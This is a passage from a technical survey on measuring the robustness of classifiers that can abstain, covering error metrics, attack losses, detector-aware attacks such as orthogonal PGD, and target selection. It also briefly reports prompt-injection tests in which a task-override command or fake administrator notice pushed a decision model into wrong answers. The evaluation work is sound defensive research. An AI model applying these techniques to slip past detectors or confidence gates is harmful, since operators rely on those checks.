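The natural error is 20%. The robust error with detection is 34%, which counts the 200 inputs that the classifier did not classify correctly at the start and the 140 that it classified correctly at first but put in a wrong class after the attack. The any-wrong-class adversarial error is lower, at 25%, because it leaves out the 90 inputs on which the classifier abstained both before and after the attack. In general, robust error with detection lies between any-wrong-class adversarial error and standard robust error.

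The condition on clean inputs also lets Tramèr compare abstaining classifiers with those that always answer. Suppose an abstaining classifier meets both conditions for some input at radius $\epsilon$, and an attacker moves this input by at most $\epsilon/2$. If the classifier abstains on the moved input, a defender can search within $\epsilon/2$ of it for any input the classifier answers, and return that answer. The search always succeeds because the original input is within range and the classifier answers it. The input it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, where all the classifier's answers are correct. This procedure gives a classifier that always answers and is robust at $\epsilon/2$, though the search is too slow for practical use.

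Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. Later re-evaluations broke many of these detectors completely. So a surprisingly low adversarial error for an abstaining classifier is a reason to suspect that the attack was weak.

### Why adversarial error should come first

Adversarial error matches a targeted attacker's goal. Birur and colleagues give the example of a scanner that looks for passwords and keys in public code. Someone who wants it to dismiss a real credential needs the answer "placeholder or test", not just any wrong answer. In the invented run, such an attacker would count the 100 inputs in other wrong classes and the 350 abstentions as failures.

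This argument holds only if the evaluator has identified the attacker's goal correctly. If a fraudster is happy with either "approve" or "approve in part", both belong in the target set, as in Wu and Lim's formula. Hu and colleagues also describe an attacker who wants to lower the confidence of correct answers and flood the reviewers with cases, and adversarial error doesn't measure that. The attacker's goal also doesn't cover all of the operator's losses. An attack meant to produce "speed limit" fails if it produces "give way", but the car may still cross the junction without stopping. The operator should therefore also look at the any-wrong-class figure, which is 25% in the example.

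Another advantage of adversarial error is that an attack gets no credit for merely disrupting the classifier. If an attack covers images with so much noise that the classifier recognises nothing and always abstains, the adversarial error is zero, but the failure rate with abstentions counted is 100%. The disruption may itself be harmful, depending on the consequences of an abstention. The advantage also depends on the classifier abstaining when it can't recognise anything. Most of the classifiers that Laidlaw and Feizi trained with an "abstain" class abstained on practically every image of pure noise, but one abstained on none. Noise can still make a classifier like that choose the target class by accident.

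A control run shows how much of the score is accidental. The evaluator applies perturbations of the same size, chosen without a target, and counts how often the classifier still gives the target answer. If this happened 5% of the time in the invented run, only about 10 of the 15 percentage points would come from the attacker's choice of perturbation. Hu and colleagues use a simpler control, which is to send the unchanged questions again. Jev got 0.17% of those calls wrong, so random variation in its answers explains very little of their attacks' success. But this control doesn't measure the effect of an arbitrary edit of the same length.

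A rate among answered inputs can mislead because its denominator changes with the number of abstentions. Suppose an operator raises the confidence threshold, and 300 of the 400 correct answers in the invented run become abstentions while all the wrong answers stay above the threshold. The attacker still reaches the target on 150 inputs, so the adversarial error stays at 15%. But the classifier now answers only 350 inputs, so the target rate among answered inputs rises from 23.1% to 42.9%. In an extreme case, an attack that causes 990 abstentions and 10 target answers has a target rate of 100% among answered inputs and an adversarial error of 1%.

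Hu and colleagues' results contain a milder example. They placed either a command to override the task or a fake administrator notice in the input, and accepted Jev's answers using a confidence threshold of 0.8. The error rates among accepted answers were close, at 98.1% with the command and 95.7% with the notice, but 42.1% of answers were accepted with the command and only 32.1% with the notice. Wrong answers that the service would execute therefore made up 41.3% of all attacked requests with the command and 30.7% with the notice. These figures count every wrong answer, but $T$ is calculated the same way for the target alone, as coverage multiplied by the target rate among answered inputs.

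The rate among answered inputs is still useful. An operator who knows that an attack is under way can use it to judge how far to trust an answer that has passed the gate. It is also the better measure of the danger if the attacker has unlimited, independent retries after each abstention. In the invented run, it is 23.1% instead of 15%.

### The classifier that always abstains

The main objection to adversarial error is that a useless classifier can get a perfect score by abstaining on every input. Al Makdah and colleagues' digit classifiers do this when the confidence threshold reaches 1.

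The usual reply is that evaluators must also report natural error, which is 100% for a classifier that always abstains. Al Makdah and colleagues count abstentions in natural error but not in adversarial error because, they argue, abstaining is worse than a correct decision but can be better than a wrong one. A classifier that abstains on a clean input has failed to do its job, but on a perturbed input it has avoided the mistake that the attacker wanted. Neither always abstaining nor never abstaining is an advantage on both measures, though Al Makdah and colleagues note that other definitions are possible.

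A test on a real classifier shows why the second figure is necessary. Laidlaw and Feizi tested a photograph classifier with and without a rule that made it abstain near its decision boundary. The widest version of the rule cut the any-wrong-class adversarial error from 50.9% to 11.7%, but it raised the natural error from 22.9% to 50.3%, nearly all of it abstentions. Someone who saw only the adversarial error wouldn't know that the classifier now refused almost half of ordinary photographs.

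Combining the two figures doesn't always remove the problem. Laidlaw and Feizi propose to minimise $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \lambda\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of adversarial errors. A classifier that always abstains scores 1 whatever the value of $\lambda$. The classifier in the invented run has a natural error of 0.20 and an any-wrong-class adversarial error of 0.25, so it scores $0.20 + 0.25\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 3.2, always abstaining scores better. That ranking may be right if wrong answers are that harmful, but then the operator shouldn't use this classifier at all, which is easier to notice when the two figures are reported separately.

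A classifier that abstains on everything has a high natural error, but one that answers clean inputs and abstains whenever they change can have a low one. Chen and colleagues therefore penalize abstentions on slightly perturbed inputs. Two classifiers could both have a natural error of 5% and an adversarial error of zero, while one answers 95% of attacked inputs correctly and the other answers none of them. Coverage on the attacked inputs should be reported with both errors because it distinguishes these classifiers.

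### Counting only inputs first answered correctly

Like Hu and colleagues, Birur and colleagues leave out of the denominator any questions that the model gets wrong before the attack. *VisualJevBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on decision models that read images, does the same. The resulting figure is usually called the attack success rate.

This restriction is sound for untargeted attacks on a model that always answers, but for a targeted attack on an abstaining classifier, it leaves out some of the attacker's real gains. In the invented run, 800 inputs were correct at the start and 100 of these ended in the target class, so the targeted attack success rate is 12.5% instead of 15%. The restriction drops 50 of the 150 target answers. The classifier was already wrong on 20 of those inputs, and the attack may not have caused some of these target answers. On the other 30, the classifier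 had abstained before the attack. If these were fraudulent insurance claims, the attack would have gotten them approved automatically instead of examined by a person.

The restricted figure can also be higher than the unrestricted one. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that the classifier first answers correctly, $T_c$ the target rate among them and $T_o$ the target rate among the others. Then

$$T = p\,T_c + (1-p)\,T_o.$$

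In the example, $0.8 \times 12.5\% + 0.2 \times 25\% = 15\%$. The restriction lowers the rate whenever the excluded inputs are easier to push into the target class than the rest, as one might expect if the classifier was already unsure about them. If none of the excluded inputs had ended in the target class, all 150 target answers would have come from the other 800 inputs, and the restricted rate would have been 18.8%. The restriction makes no difference when the classifier starts out correct on every input, as it did in all 510 of Wu and Lim's cases.

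Comparisons of accuracy are misleading when the figures have different denominators. Hu and colleagues report that attacks reduced Jev's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.8%, a relative drop of 42.1%. But the first figure covers all 862 questions, while the second leaves out those that Jev got wrong at the start. On the same set of questions, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 53.9%, a relative drop of 45.7%. The problem is worse in comparisons between models, because each model has its own set of correct answers. Birur and colleagues therefore report the denominator for every model and calculate accuracy under attack over all records. They count a record as surviving only if the model answered it correctly at first and the attacker could not force any of the wrong answers.

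Evaluators of text attacks must also decide how to count edits that change the correct answer. Hu and colleagues exclude these edits and get an overall attack success rate of 46.3%, which is how often a valid edit fooled the model. Counting them as failed attempts gives 32.3%, which is how often the search produced a usable attack. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that checking whether the original label was still correct substantially reduced the measured success of attacks on text and images.

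An evaluator can publish a table of outcomes before and after the attack, like the one for the invented run, so that readers can calculate the rate over all inputs, over those the classifier first answered correctly, or over those on which it first abstained. The evaluator should also give the number of edits removed from the count.

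## Building an attack that must also prevent abstention

The reliability of a measured adversarial error depends on the attack used, and most standard attacks are designed for classifiers that cannot abstain. For example, a perturbation might give the target class a probability of 0.45, the true class 0.40 and a third class 0.15. If the classifier must choose a class, the attack has succeeded, and a typical implementation stops there. A classifier that abstains below a confidence of 0.8 would abstain on this input, and the evaluator would record a failed attack. If a few more steps within the same radius would have raised the target's probability above 0.8, the measured adversarial error is too low.

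### Projected gradient descent

Many of the strongest attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD), which requires access to the network's internals. The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that is high when the output is what the attacker wants, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the radius.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, which shows for every number in the image whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss.
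3. Move every number by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region. For the $L_\infty$ distance, this means clipping any number that has moved further than the radius.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the attack succeeds or the steps run out.

For the $L_\infty$ distance, one round is usually

$$\tilde{x}^{(s+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\!\left(\tilde{x}^{(s)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla\ell(\tilde{x}^{(s)})\right),$$

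where $s$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\ell$ is the loss and $\Pi$ is the projection. With a radius of 8/255, a pixel value that started at 120 and would now move to 129 goes back to 128. The attacker's goal enters only through $\ell$, so adapting PGD to a classifier that may abstain mostly means changing the loss.

### Losses for a network with an "abstain" class

For a classifier that always answers, a common loss is the lead of the best other class over the true class $y$. With $z_i$ for the score of class $i$,

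$$\ell_{\text{cw}} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

If the network has an "abstain" class $a$, this formula treats it as one more wrong class. Take scores of 2 for the true class, 3 for the best wrong class and 5 for "abstain". The loss is $5-2=3$, which looks like a success, but the classifier abstains. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore use

$$\ell_{\text{abstain}} = \max_{i\notin\{y,a\}} z_i - \max(z_y, z_a).$$

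In the example this is $3-5=-2$. It is positive only if a wrong class scores above both the true class and "abstain". They also try three variants, where $S$ is the total number of steps:

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_{\text{sum}} &= \max_{i\notin\{y,a\}} z_i - (z_y + z_a),\\
\ell_{\text{interp}} &= (1-s/S)\,\ell_{\text{cw}} + (s/S)\,\ell_{\text{abstain}},\\
\ell_{\text{switch}} &= \begin{cases}\ell_{\text{cw}} & \text{if } s < S/2,\\ \ell_{\text{abstain}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
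\end{aligned}$$

The interpolated and switching losses first move the image away from the true class and deal with "abstain" later. The sum loss pushes down the scores of both the true class and "abstain" throughout. However, lowering every score by the same amount raises $\ell_{\text{sum}}$ by that amount without changing the probabilities, so the search can increase the loss without getting closer to an error. This may be one reason the sum loss found the fewest errors on six of the eight photograph classifiers that Laidlaw and Feizi trained with an "abstain" class.

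Their other two attacks adapt DeepFool, which doesn't take steps of a fixed size. At each step it approximates the scores by linear functions and jumps to the nearest point where, according to the approximation, a wrong class would win. The simpler adaptation looks only at the boundary with whichever of $y$ and $a$ currently scores higher. A jump across that boundary can land where the other one wins, typically in the abstain region. DeepFool-Abstain considers both boundaries. For a wrong class $i$, it finds the smallest change $\delta$ that satisfies both conditions:

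$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_\infty \quad\text{such that}\quad (z_i - z_j) + \delta\cdot\nabla(z_i - z_j) \ge 0 \ \text{ for } j = y \text{ and } j = a.$$

The method then clips the result to the allowed radius and repeats the calculation from the new point. Although it is more careful than the simpler adaptation, it found fewer errors on all eight photograph classifiers.

### Aiming at one target class

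All six attacks accept any wrong class, so they measure any-wrong-class adversarial error. For a targeted attack, the score of the target class $t$ must beat those of the true class, "abstain" and every other wrong class:

$$\ell_{\text{target}} = z_t - \max_{i\neq t} z_i, \qquad i \in \mathcal{Y}\cup\{a\}.$$

This is positive exactly when the classifier returns the target.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses the same margin with the sign reversed and a limit $\kappa$ on how far the target needs to lead. At $\kappa = 0$, an image that the network only just assigns to the target is enough. A larger $\kappa$ makes the network more confident in the target but usually requires a larger perturbation.

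### Aiming above a confidence threshold

If the classifier abstains below a confidence threshold $\theta$, there is no abstain score to beat. The attacker needs $p_t \ge \theta$. Writing $p_t$ with the softmax formula at temperature $\tau$ and rearranging gives

$$z_t - \tau\log\sum_{i\neq t}\exp(z_i/\tau) \;\ge\; \tau\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

The left side is the loss to maximise, and the right side is the value at which the attack may stop. If $\theta$ is below 1/2, the target must also be the top class. In the opening example at temperature 1, the target leads the true class by $\log(0.45/0.40)\approx 0.12$, which is enough under forced choice. The new loss is $\log(0.45/0.55)\approx -0.20$ and has to reach $\log 4\approx 1.39$. With the other scores fixed, the attacker would have to raise the target score by about 1.6.

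The formula also shows how large $\kappa$ must be. A lead of $\tau\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$ over the runner-up is necessary, and adding $\tau\log(k-1)$ to that lead, where $k$ is the number of classes, is sufficient. With ten classes, a threshold of 0.8 and temperature 1, the required lead is between 1.39 and 3.58, depending on how the remaining probability is spread.

The left side equals $\tau\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$, so an attacker who can't see the scores can calculate it from the returned probability. This matters for decision models behind a confidence gate. With four options, a gate at 0.8 on Jev's confidence scale requires a probability of 0.85, or log-odds of 1.73.

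### What single attacks miss

Laidlaw and Feizi tested their attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a WideResNet-28-5 network with about 9.1 million parameters. The radius was 8/255. Each of the four PGD attacks took 100 steps of 0.16/255, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. The two DeepFool attacks took up to 50 steps, and the researchers left them out of training to test the network against unfamiliar attacks.

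They trained with two different losses for perturbed images. One is $-\log(p_y + p_a)$, and the other is the product $(-\log p_y)(-\log p_a)$. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the perturbed images count. For the classifier trained with the product loss at weight 1/2, which had a natural error of 35.6%, the attacks gave these results:

| Attack | Any-wrong-class adversarial error |
|---|---|
| PGD, abstain loss | 18.5% |
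| PGD, sum loss | 10.2% |
| PGD, interpolated loss | 21.4% |
| PGD, switching loss | 22.3% |
| DeepFool | 15.7% |
| DeepFool-Abstain | 13.7% |
| Any of the six | 28.2% |

Running only the best of these attacks would have missed about a fifth of the images that at least one attack broke, and running only the sum loss would have missed almost two thirds. The best attack also varied across the eight classifiers, so an evaluator could not have known in advance which one to run. Plain DeepFool was best on three classifiers, the interpolated and switching losses on two each, and the abstain loss on one.

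The gap also depends on how often the classifier abstains. For a classifier that abstained on 3.7% of clean photographs, the best single attack gave 54.0% and the union 55.2%. For one that abstained on 46.5%, they gave 9.0% and 12.1%, so the union was about a third higher. Using a single attack to compare classifiers therefore tends to favour those that abstain often.

Results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were more extreme. Attacks using the interpolated and switching losses each gave an adversarial error of 0.0% on all six classifiers trained to abstain. The union of the six attacks gave between 3.4% and 6.7%.

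### Why the search fails

Laidlaw and Feizi ran into three problems when they generated perturbed images for training, and all of them can also spoil an evaluation. One is gradient masking, in which a successful perturbation exists but the gradient gives the search no useful direction. This happened when they tried to maximise the training losses directly. A likely reason is that the derivative of $-\log(p_y+p_a)$ with respect to a wrong class's score equals that class's probability, which is close to zero when the network abstains with near certainty. The loss is then almost flat. The attacks use losses based on scores because those keep a clear slope there. Laidlaw and Feizi also chose smooth activation functions for the network to reduce masking.

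An attack can also overshoot. Sometimes a wrong class wins only in a narrow gap between the region of the correct class and the abstain region, and a large step jumps over it. For training on CIFAR-10 with the abstain loss, the attack started with a step of 4/255 and multiplied it by 0.8 each time, reaching about 0.5/255 by the tenth step. The early steps can still cross the whole allowed region, while the later ones are small enough to stop in a gap.

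The search can also get stuck at a local maximum, where every small step lowers the loss even though a better point lies further away. An image deep in the abstain region may have a usable wrong class on the far side, but a search that always avoids "abstain" never crosses to it. The interpolated and switching losses can cross because at first they do not distinguish abstaining from being wrong. Laidlaw and Feizi found that these two losses tended to reach errors on the far side of the abstain region, while the abstain and sum losses tended to find errors in the narrow gaps. This helps explain why the union was so much higher than any single result. A network trained against only the abstain loss or only the interpolated loss tended to be weak against the other, so Laidlaw and Feizi alternated between the two at random during training.

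An evaluator can check for such failures by removing the limit on the radius. The attacker could then replace the image with any image that the classifier confidently puts in the target class. If such images exist, a working attack should succeed almost every time. If it doesn't, the low adversarial error at the normal radius may only reflect a poor search.

### Attacking a classifier and its detector together

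When a separate detector decides whether to release a classifier's answer, the attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors, using only targeted attacks. One of them adds a class for adversarial images, which works like an "abstain" class. This defended classifier caught 98.5% of the adversarial images they made by attacking the ordinary digit classifier. They then attacked the defended classifier directly and succeeded every time, while the average $L_2$ size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

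For a detector that is a separate network, they merged the two into one classifier with an additional class. If $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's output, positive when it flags the image, the score of the extra class is

$$(Z_D(x) + 1)\cdot\max_{i} z_i(x).$$

As long as the top score is positive, the extra class has the highest score exactly when the detector flags the image. The attacker can then apply the targeted loss, treating this class as "abstain". The attack again succeeded on every digit image, with an average perturbation of 2.31.

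The same method failed against a detector that runs the network many times with random parts switched off and flags an image if the answers vary. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the detector's uncertainty measure, which uses probabilities instead of scores and so varies too widely in size for their search. They changed the loss to the sum of the targeted losses over many fixed versions of the randomised network. Success rose to 98%, so an evaluator who had stopped after the failed attempt would have wrongly reported a strong defence. On digits, the perturbations had to grow to 3.68, almost large enough for people to notice.

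A more common approach is to minimise $\mathcal{L} + \lambda g$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the classifier returns the target, $g$ is low when the detector accepts the image, and $\lambda$ is now a weight the attacker chooses. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain why this often fails in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. The search may keep lowering $g$ long after the detector accepts the image, while the classifier still returns the correct class. They call this perturbation waste. The right $\lambda$ differs between images and may change during a single search.

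Their selective attack works on one goal at a time. If the classifier doesn't yet return the target, it takes a step to reduce $\mathcal{L}$, and otherwise it takes a step to reduce $g$. But a step that helps with one can undo progress on the other. Their orthogonal attack therefore removes the part of the step that would change the other quantity. While the classifier still has to be fooled, the direction is

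$$\nabla\mathcal{L} - \frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g,$$

which is at right angles to $\nabla g$, so a small step along it leaves $g$ nearly unchanged. Once the classifier returns the target, the two gradients swap roles.

Bryniarski and colleagues chose each target at random and set every detector to flag 5% of clean images. They counted a success only if the classifier returned the target and the detector accepted it, so their success rate is adversarial error at a false rejection rate of about 5%. At a radius of 0.01, about 2.6/255, they compared it with the success rates that the original evaluations implied:

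| Detector | What it examines | Original evaluation | Orthogonal | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Traces of planted weaknesses | 2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Activity inside the network | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Disagreement with a second classifier | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% |
| Steganalysis | Relations between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% | not run |

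At a radius of about 8/255, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time against all four detectors. Even when the detectors flagged half of all clean images, it succeeded 62% to 98% of the time. For the steganalysis detector, the researchers replaced the original decision rule with a small neural network, so that result is stronger evidence against the features the detector examines than against the exact published system. The Dense Layer Analysis row shows that the more elaborate attack can be much weaker. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their attack blindly to other defences.

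### Adaptive tests in 2026

Recent work includes the detector in the attack more often, but the quality of the tests varies. *USAD* (2026) proposes a statistical detector and tests it with PGD on the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic. Both terms have a fixed weight of one, so if they differ much in size, PGD may mostly optimize one of them.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked each detector using that detector's own score. They used three image collections, CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and STL-10 (larger photographs), and set the detectors to reject about 5% of clean images. An ordinary confidence threshold accepted between 97.2% and 99.9% of the images that had made the classifier return the target. Three other simple detectors accepted at least 97%. Their own detector, a second network trained against such attacks, accepted 51% to 57%. In a separate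 test on CIFAR-10, leaving out that training raised the acceptance rate from 53.8% to 99.8%. These rates exclude attacks that failed to make the classifier return the target, but at least 96.4% of attacks succeeded in doing so.

The second network did much worse when they measured perturbations by $L_2$ distance with a radius of 3.0. It then accepted 95.6% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but only 37.6% on STL-10. They treat this as a weakness against a different type of perturbation, but the larger budget is probably part of the reason. On a 32 by 32 pixel image, changing every number by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of only about 1.7, so the new limit allows everything the old one did and much more. STL-10 images at their full size of 96 by 96 pixels would reach a distance of 5.2 under the old limit, so 3.0 would no longer be the larger budget.

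*GraphRectify* (2026) compares detectors under four detector-aware attacks, giving each attack the same images and random starting points for every detector so that a lucky start can't decide the comparison. Keeping the detector secret may not help much. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), an attack that lowered the score of one detector also reduced the detection rate of a related one to zero, although it used unusually large perturbations.

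### Choosing the targets

A targeted attack also needs a rule for choosing the targets, and this rule can change the result as much as the choice of loss function does. Suppose an evaluator tries all nine wrong classes on each of 100 images, and the attack can reach all nine on 20 images, three on another 30 and none on the remaining 50.

| Choice of target | Adversarial error |
|---|---|
| Easiest for each image | 50% |
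| Random | 30% on average |
| Hardest for each image | 20% |

The random figure is the 270 successful image-target pairs divided by 900. The 50% measures how often the attacker can force at least one wrong class, while the 20% measures how often they can force whichever answer they like. All three figures are correct, but readers can't interpret one unless the evaluator names the rule behind it.

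Random targets are a sensible default when the attacker's goal is unknown. Vashagh and Razavi-Far balance the targets instead, with 100 successful attacks for each class, so that a few easy classes don't dominate. In either case, the evaluator should choose the targets before the attack and exclude "abstain" from the options.

The nearest class is a guess at the easiest one to target, and finding it takes little compute. "Nearest" can mean the wrong class with the highest score on the clean image, or the one whose boundary is closest. DeepFool estimates the distance to a class's boundary by dividing the gap between its score and the current class's score by how fast that gap can shrink as the image changes, so a class with a lower score may still be nearer. For a classifier that may abstain, the estimate has to include the boundary with the abstain region.

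Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, measured how much the choice of target class matters on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They used two attacks that rely only on the classifier's output, and the classifier could not abstain. Against a standard ResNet-50, aiming at the leading wrong class on the clean image succeeded 79% of the time with one attack and 96% with the other. Aiming at a random wrong class succeeded 14% and 53% of the time. These rates count any misclassification as a success, so the attacks reached the random target on at most 14% and 53% of images. On two networks trained to resist attacks, aiming at a leading class had no significant advantage over an untargeted attack, because most images were either easy to get misclassified or could not be attacked successfully, whatever the target.

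Trying every wrong class as the target, as Birur and colleagues did for decision models, avoids having to guess which one to use and shows which wrong answers an attacker can force. With ten classes and 100 steps per target, this takes 900 gradient calculations per image for each loss. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes it would take 99,900, so an evaluator might use one random target per image for the main result and try every class on a small sample. If the deployment makes the attacker's goal clear, as with a fraudulent claim that needs the answer "approve", the evaluator should use that target and put the computation into more losses and starting points.

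## Comparing classifiers at equal cost

An operator can lower any classifier's adversarial error by making it abstain more often. An adversarial error of 12% therefore indicates a better classifier than one of 29% only if the two classifiers also fail on about the same share of unattacked inputs. An evaluator can measure this failure rate as natural error or as the false rejection rate.

### Abstaining near the decision boundary

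Laidlaw and Feizi worked out what abstention costs for one simple rule. Take a classifier $g$ that always answers. The margin $\gamma(x)$ of an input $x$ is the largest radius within which no change to $x$ alters $g$'s answer. The margin rule turns $g$ into an abstaining classifier $f$ with a threshold $\gamma^*$:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \gamma(x) \le \gamma^*,\\ g(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

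The rule relies on ordinary inputs lying far from any decision boundary, while most attacked inputs have only just crossed one.

To calculate the two errors, give each margin a sign. The signed margin $\hat\gamma(x,y)$ is $\gamma(x)$ if $g$ answers correctly and $-\gamma(x)$ if it doesn't. Let $F(r)$ be the share of unattacked inputs whose signed margin is at most $r$, so that $F(0)$ is the ordinary error rate of $g$. If the attacker's radius is $\epsilon$, Theorem 1 gives

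$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) = F(\gamma^*), \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f) \le F(\epsilon-\gamma^*),$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}$ is the any-wrong-class adversarial error.

The classifier returns the right class exactly when $g$ is right and the margin exceeds $\gamma^*$, that is, when the signed margin exceeds $\gamma^*$. Every other input counts as a natural error, so the natural error rate is $F(\gamma^*)$.

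The adversarial part also relies on the fact that moving an input by some distance changes its signed margin by at most that distance. Suppose $g$ gives the same answer at two points 3 steps apart, and the first has a margin of 10 steps. Every point within 7 steps of the second is within 10 steps of the first, so the second has a margin of at least 7. If $g$ gives different answers at two points, the regions within their margins can't overlap, because a shared point would need both answers. The distance between the points is therefore at least the sum of their margins.

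If $f$ returns a wrong class on an attacked input, the signed margin there must be below $-\gamma^*$, or the rule would have abstained. The attacker moved the input by less than $\epsilon$, so the original input's signed margin was below $\epsilon-\gamma^*$. At most a fraction $F(\epsilon-\gamma^*)$ of inputs meet that condition. This is only an upper bound because the attacker must get the input deeper than $\gamma^*$ into a wrong class's region, and some of those regions are too narrow for that.

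### The trade-off on photographs

Laidlaw and Feizi tested the rule on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$, starting from a network trained on perturbed images. They estimated $F$ by attacking that network at several radii and fitting a normal distribution, which had a mean of 0.0298 and a standard deviation of 0.0406 on a scale from 0 to 1. With these values, Theorem 1 gives the predictions below.

| Threshold $\gamma^*$ | Natural error, predicted | Natural error, measured | Adversarial error, upper bound | Adversarial error, measured |
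|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no abstention) | 23% | 22.9% | 52% | 50.9% |
| 4/255 | 36% | 37.1% | 36% | 29.2% |
| 8/255 | 52% | 50.3% | 23% | 11.7% |

The predicted natural errors are within about a point of the measured ones. The adversarial errors fall further below the bound as the threshold rises. Some of that gap may come from a weak test, since Laidlaw and Feizi attacked this rule only with PGD.

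To choose between the three thresholds, one has to decide how many natural errors an adversarial error is worth. With the weighted sum $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\lambda\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}$, the choice depends on $\lambda$:

| Threshold $\gamma^*$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 1/4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no abstention) | 73.8 | **35.6** |
| 4/255 | 66.3 | 44.4 |
| 8/255 | **62.0** | 53.2 |

At equal weight the widest rule has the lowest total, and at a weight of 1/4 it is better not to abstain at all. The middle threshold has the lowest total only for weights between about 0.65 and 0.75.

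An operator can estimate the weight as $\lambda = \pi L/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the expected share of inputs that are attacked and a wrong answer under attack is $L$ times as harmful as a failure on an ordinary input. A weight of 1/4 would suit a system in which one input in five is attacked and $L = 1$. If only one input in 100 is attacked, a weight of 1 implies $L = 99$. The formula leaves out the harm from abstentions that the attack causes.

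The sum also counts an abstention on an ordinary input as heavily as a wrong answer. At 8/255, abstentions make up 47.7 of the 50.3 points of natural error. If an abstention costs 0.2 times as much as a wrong answer, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule, the operator should use abstention even if there are no attacks, because the cost per 100 unattacked inputs falls from 22.9 without abstention to 13.0 at 4/255 and 12.1 at 8/255.

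*Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2024) includes such a cost in the loss under attack, for linear classifiers with two classes. The loss on an input is 1 if the attacker can force a wrong answer and $d$ if the attacker can force only an abstention, with $d$ between 0 and 1/2. The average loss over all inputs is $(1-d)$ times the any-wrong-class adversarial error plus $d$ times the standard robust error, so an evaluator who has measured both errors can calculate it for any $d$.

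The weighted sum also counts some inputs twice. Without abstention, the 22.9% of photographs that the network gets wrong before the attack are also part of the 50.9%, so only 50.9% fail in total. Robust error with detection counts each input once. For the margin rule with a threshold $\gamma^*$ of at least $\epsilon/2$, this error equals the natural error, because an input answered correctly before the attack has a signed margin above $\gamma^*$. After the attack, the margin is still above $\gamma^*-\epsilon$, which is at least $-\gamma^*$, so the classifier answers correctly or abstains.

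By this measure the three versions score 50.9%, 37.1% and 50.3%, so the middle threshold is the best. The calculation assumes exact margins. In practice the rule runs an attack to search for a nearby change of answer, and the attack can miss one. Still, the same three pairs of errors can support any of the three thresholds, so an evaluator should publish the pairs and not just a total.

### Classifiers trained to abstain

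Laidlaw and Feizi compared the margin rule with CARL, their name for training a network with an "abstain" class. The table lists their eight CIFAR-10 networks by natural error, with the training loss for perturbed images and its weight. The last column interpolates linearly between the measured pairs for the margin rule. An operator could do at least that well by choosing randomly between two thresholds for each input, if the attacker can't predict the choice.

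| Training loss and weight | Natural error | Adversarial error | Margin rule at the same natural error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(p_y+p_a)$, 1/2 | 17.9% | 55.2% | outside its range |
| Product, 1/4 | 23.4% | 49.3% | 50.1% |
| Product, 1/3 | 30.3% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| $-\log(p_y+p_a)$, 1 | 31.9% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Product, 1/2 | 35.6% | 28.2% | 31.5% |
| $-\log(p_y+p_a)$, 2 | 41.8% | 20.1% | 23.0% |
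| $-\log(p_y+p_a)$, 4 | 45.7% | 13.9% | 17.8% |
| Product, 1 | 47.2% | 12.1% | 15.8% |

One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both errors and better on one. Only the network with errors of 35.6% and 28.2% dominates the margin rule at 4/255. No network dominates either of the other two measured versions of the rule, at 8/255 and without abstention, though the network with errors of 23.4% and 49.3% comes close to dominating the version without abstention. At equal natural error, however, six of the seven networks in range have an adversarial error 0.8 to 3.9 points lower than that of the interpolated margin rule.

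The comparison is probably unfair to CARL. An image counts as an adversarial error for CARL if any of six attacks succeeded, while the margin rule's errors come from one kind of attack. CARL also needs far less computation to run.

A classifier that dominates another may still fail on more inputs. For the network at 35.6% and 28.2%, robust error with detection could be anywhere from 35.6% to 62.5%, depending on how many of the successful attacks were on images it answered correctly before the attack. For the margin rule at 4/255, robust error with detection would be 37.1% if the margins were exact.

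On handwritten digits, with a radius of 0.3, CARL did better at low natural error. At a natural error of 1.6%, a CARL network had an adversarial error of 3.8%, compared with 8.0% for the base classifier without abstention. But no CARL network got below 3.4%, whereas the margin rule reached 0.6% at a natural error of 5.4% and 0.0% at 7.9%. The margin rule therefore seems better for an operator who needs the lowest adversarial error, but this conclusion is shaky because two of the PGD attacks on CARL also gave 0.0% on digits where other attacks succeeded.

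### The trade-off for a fixed classifier

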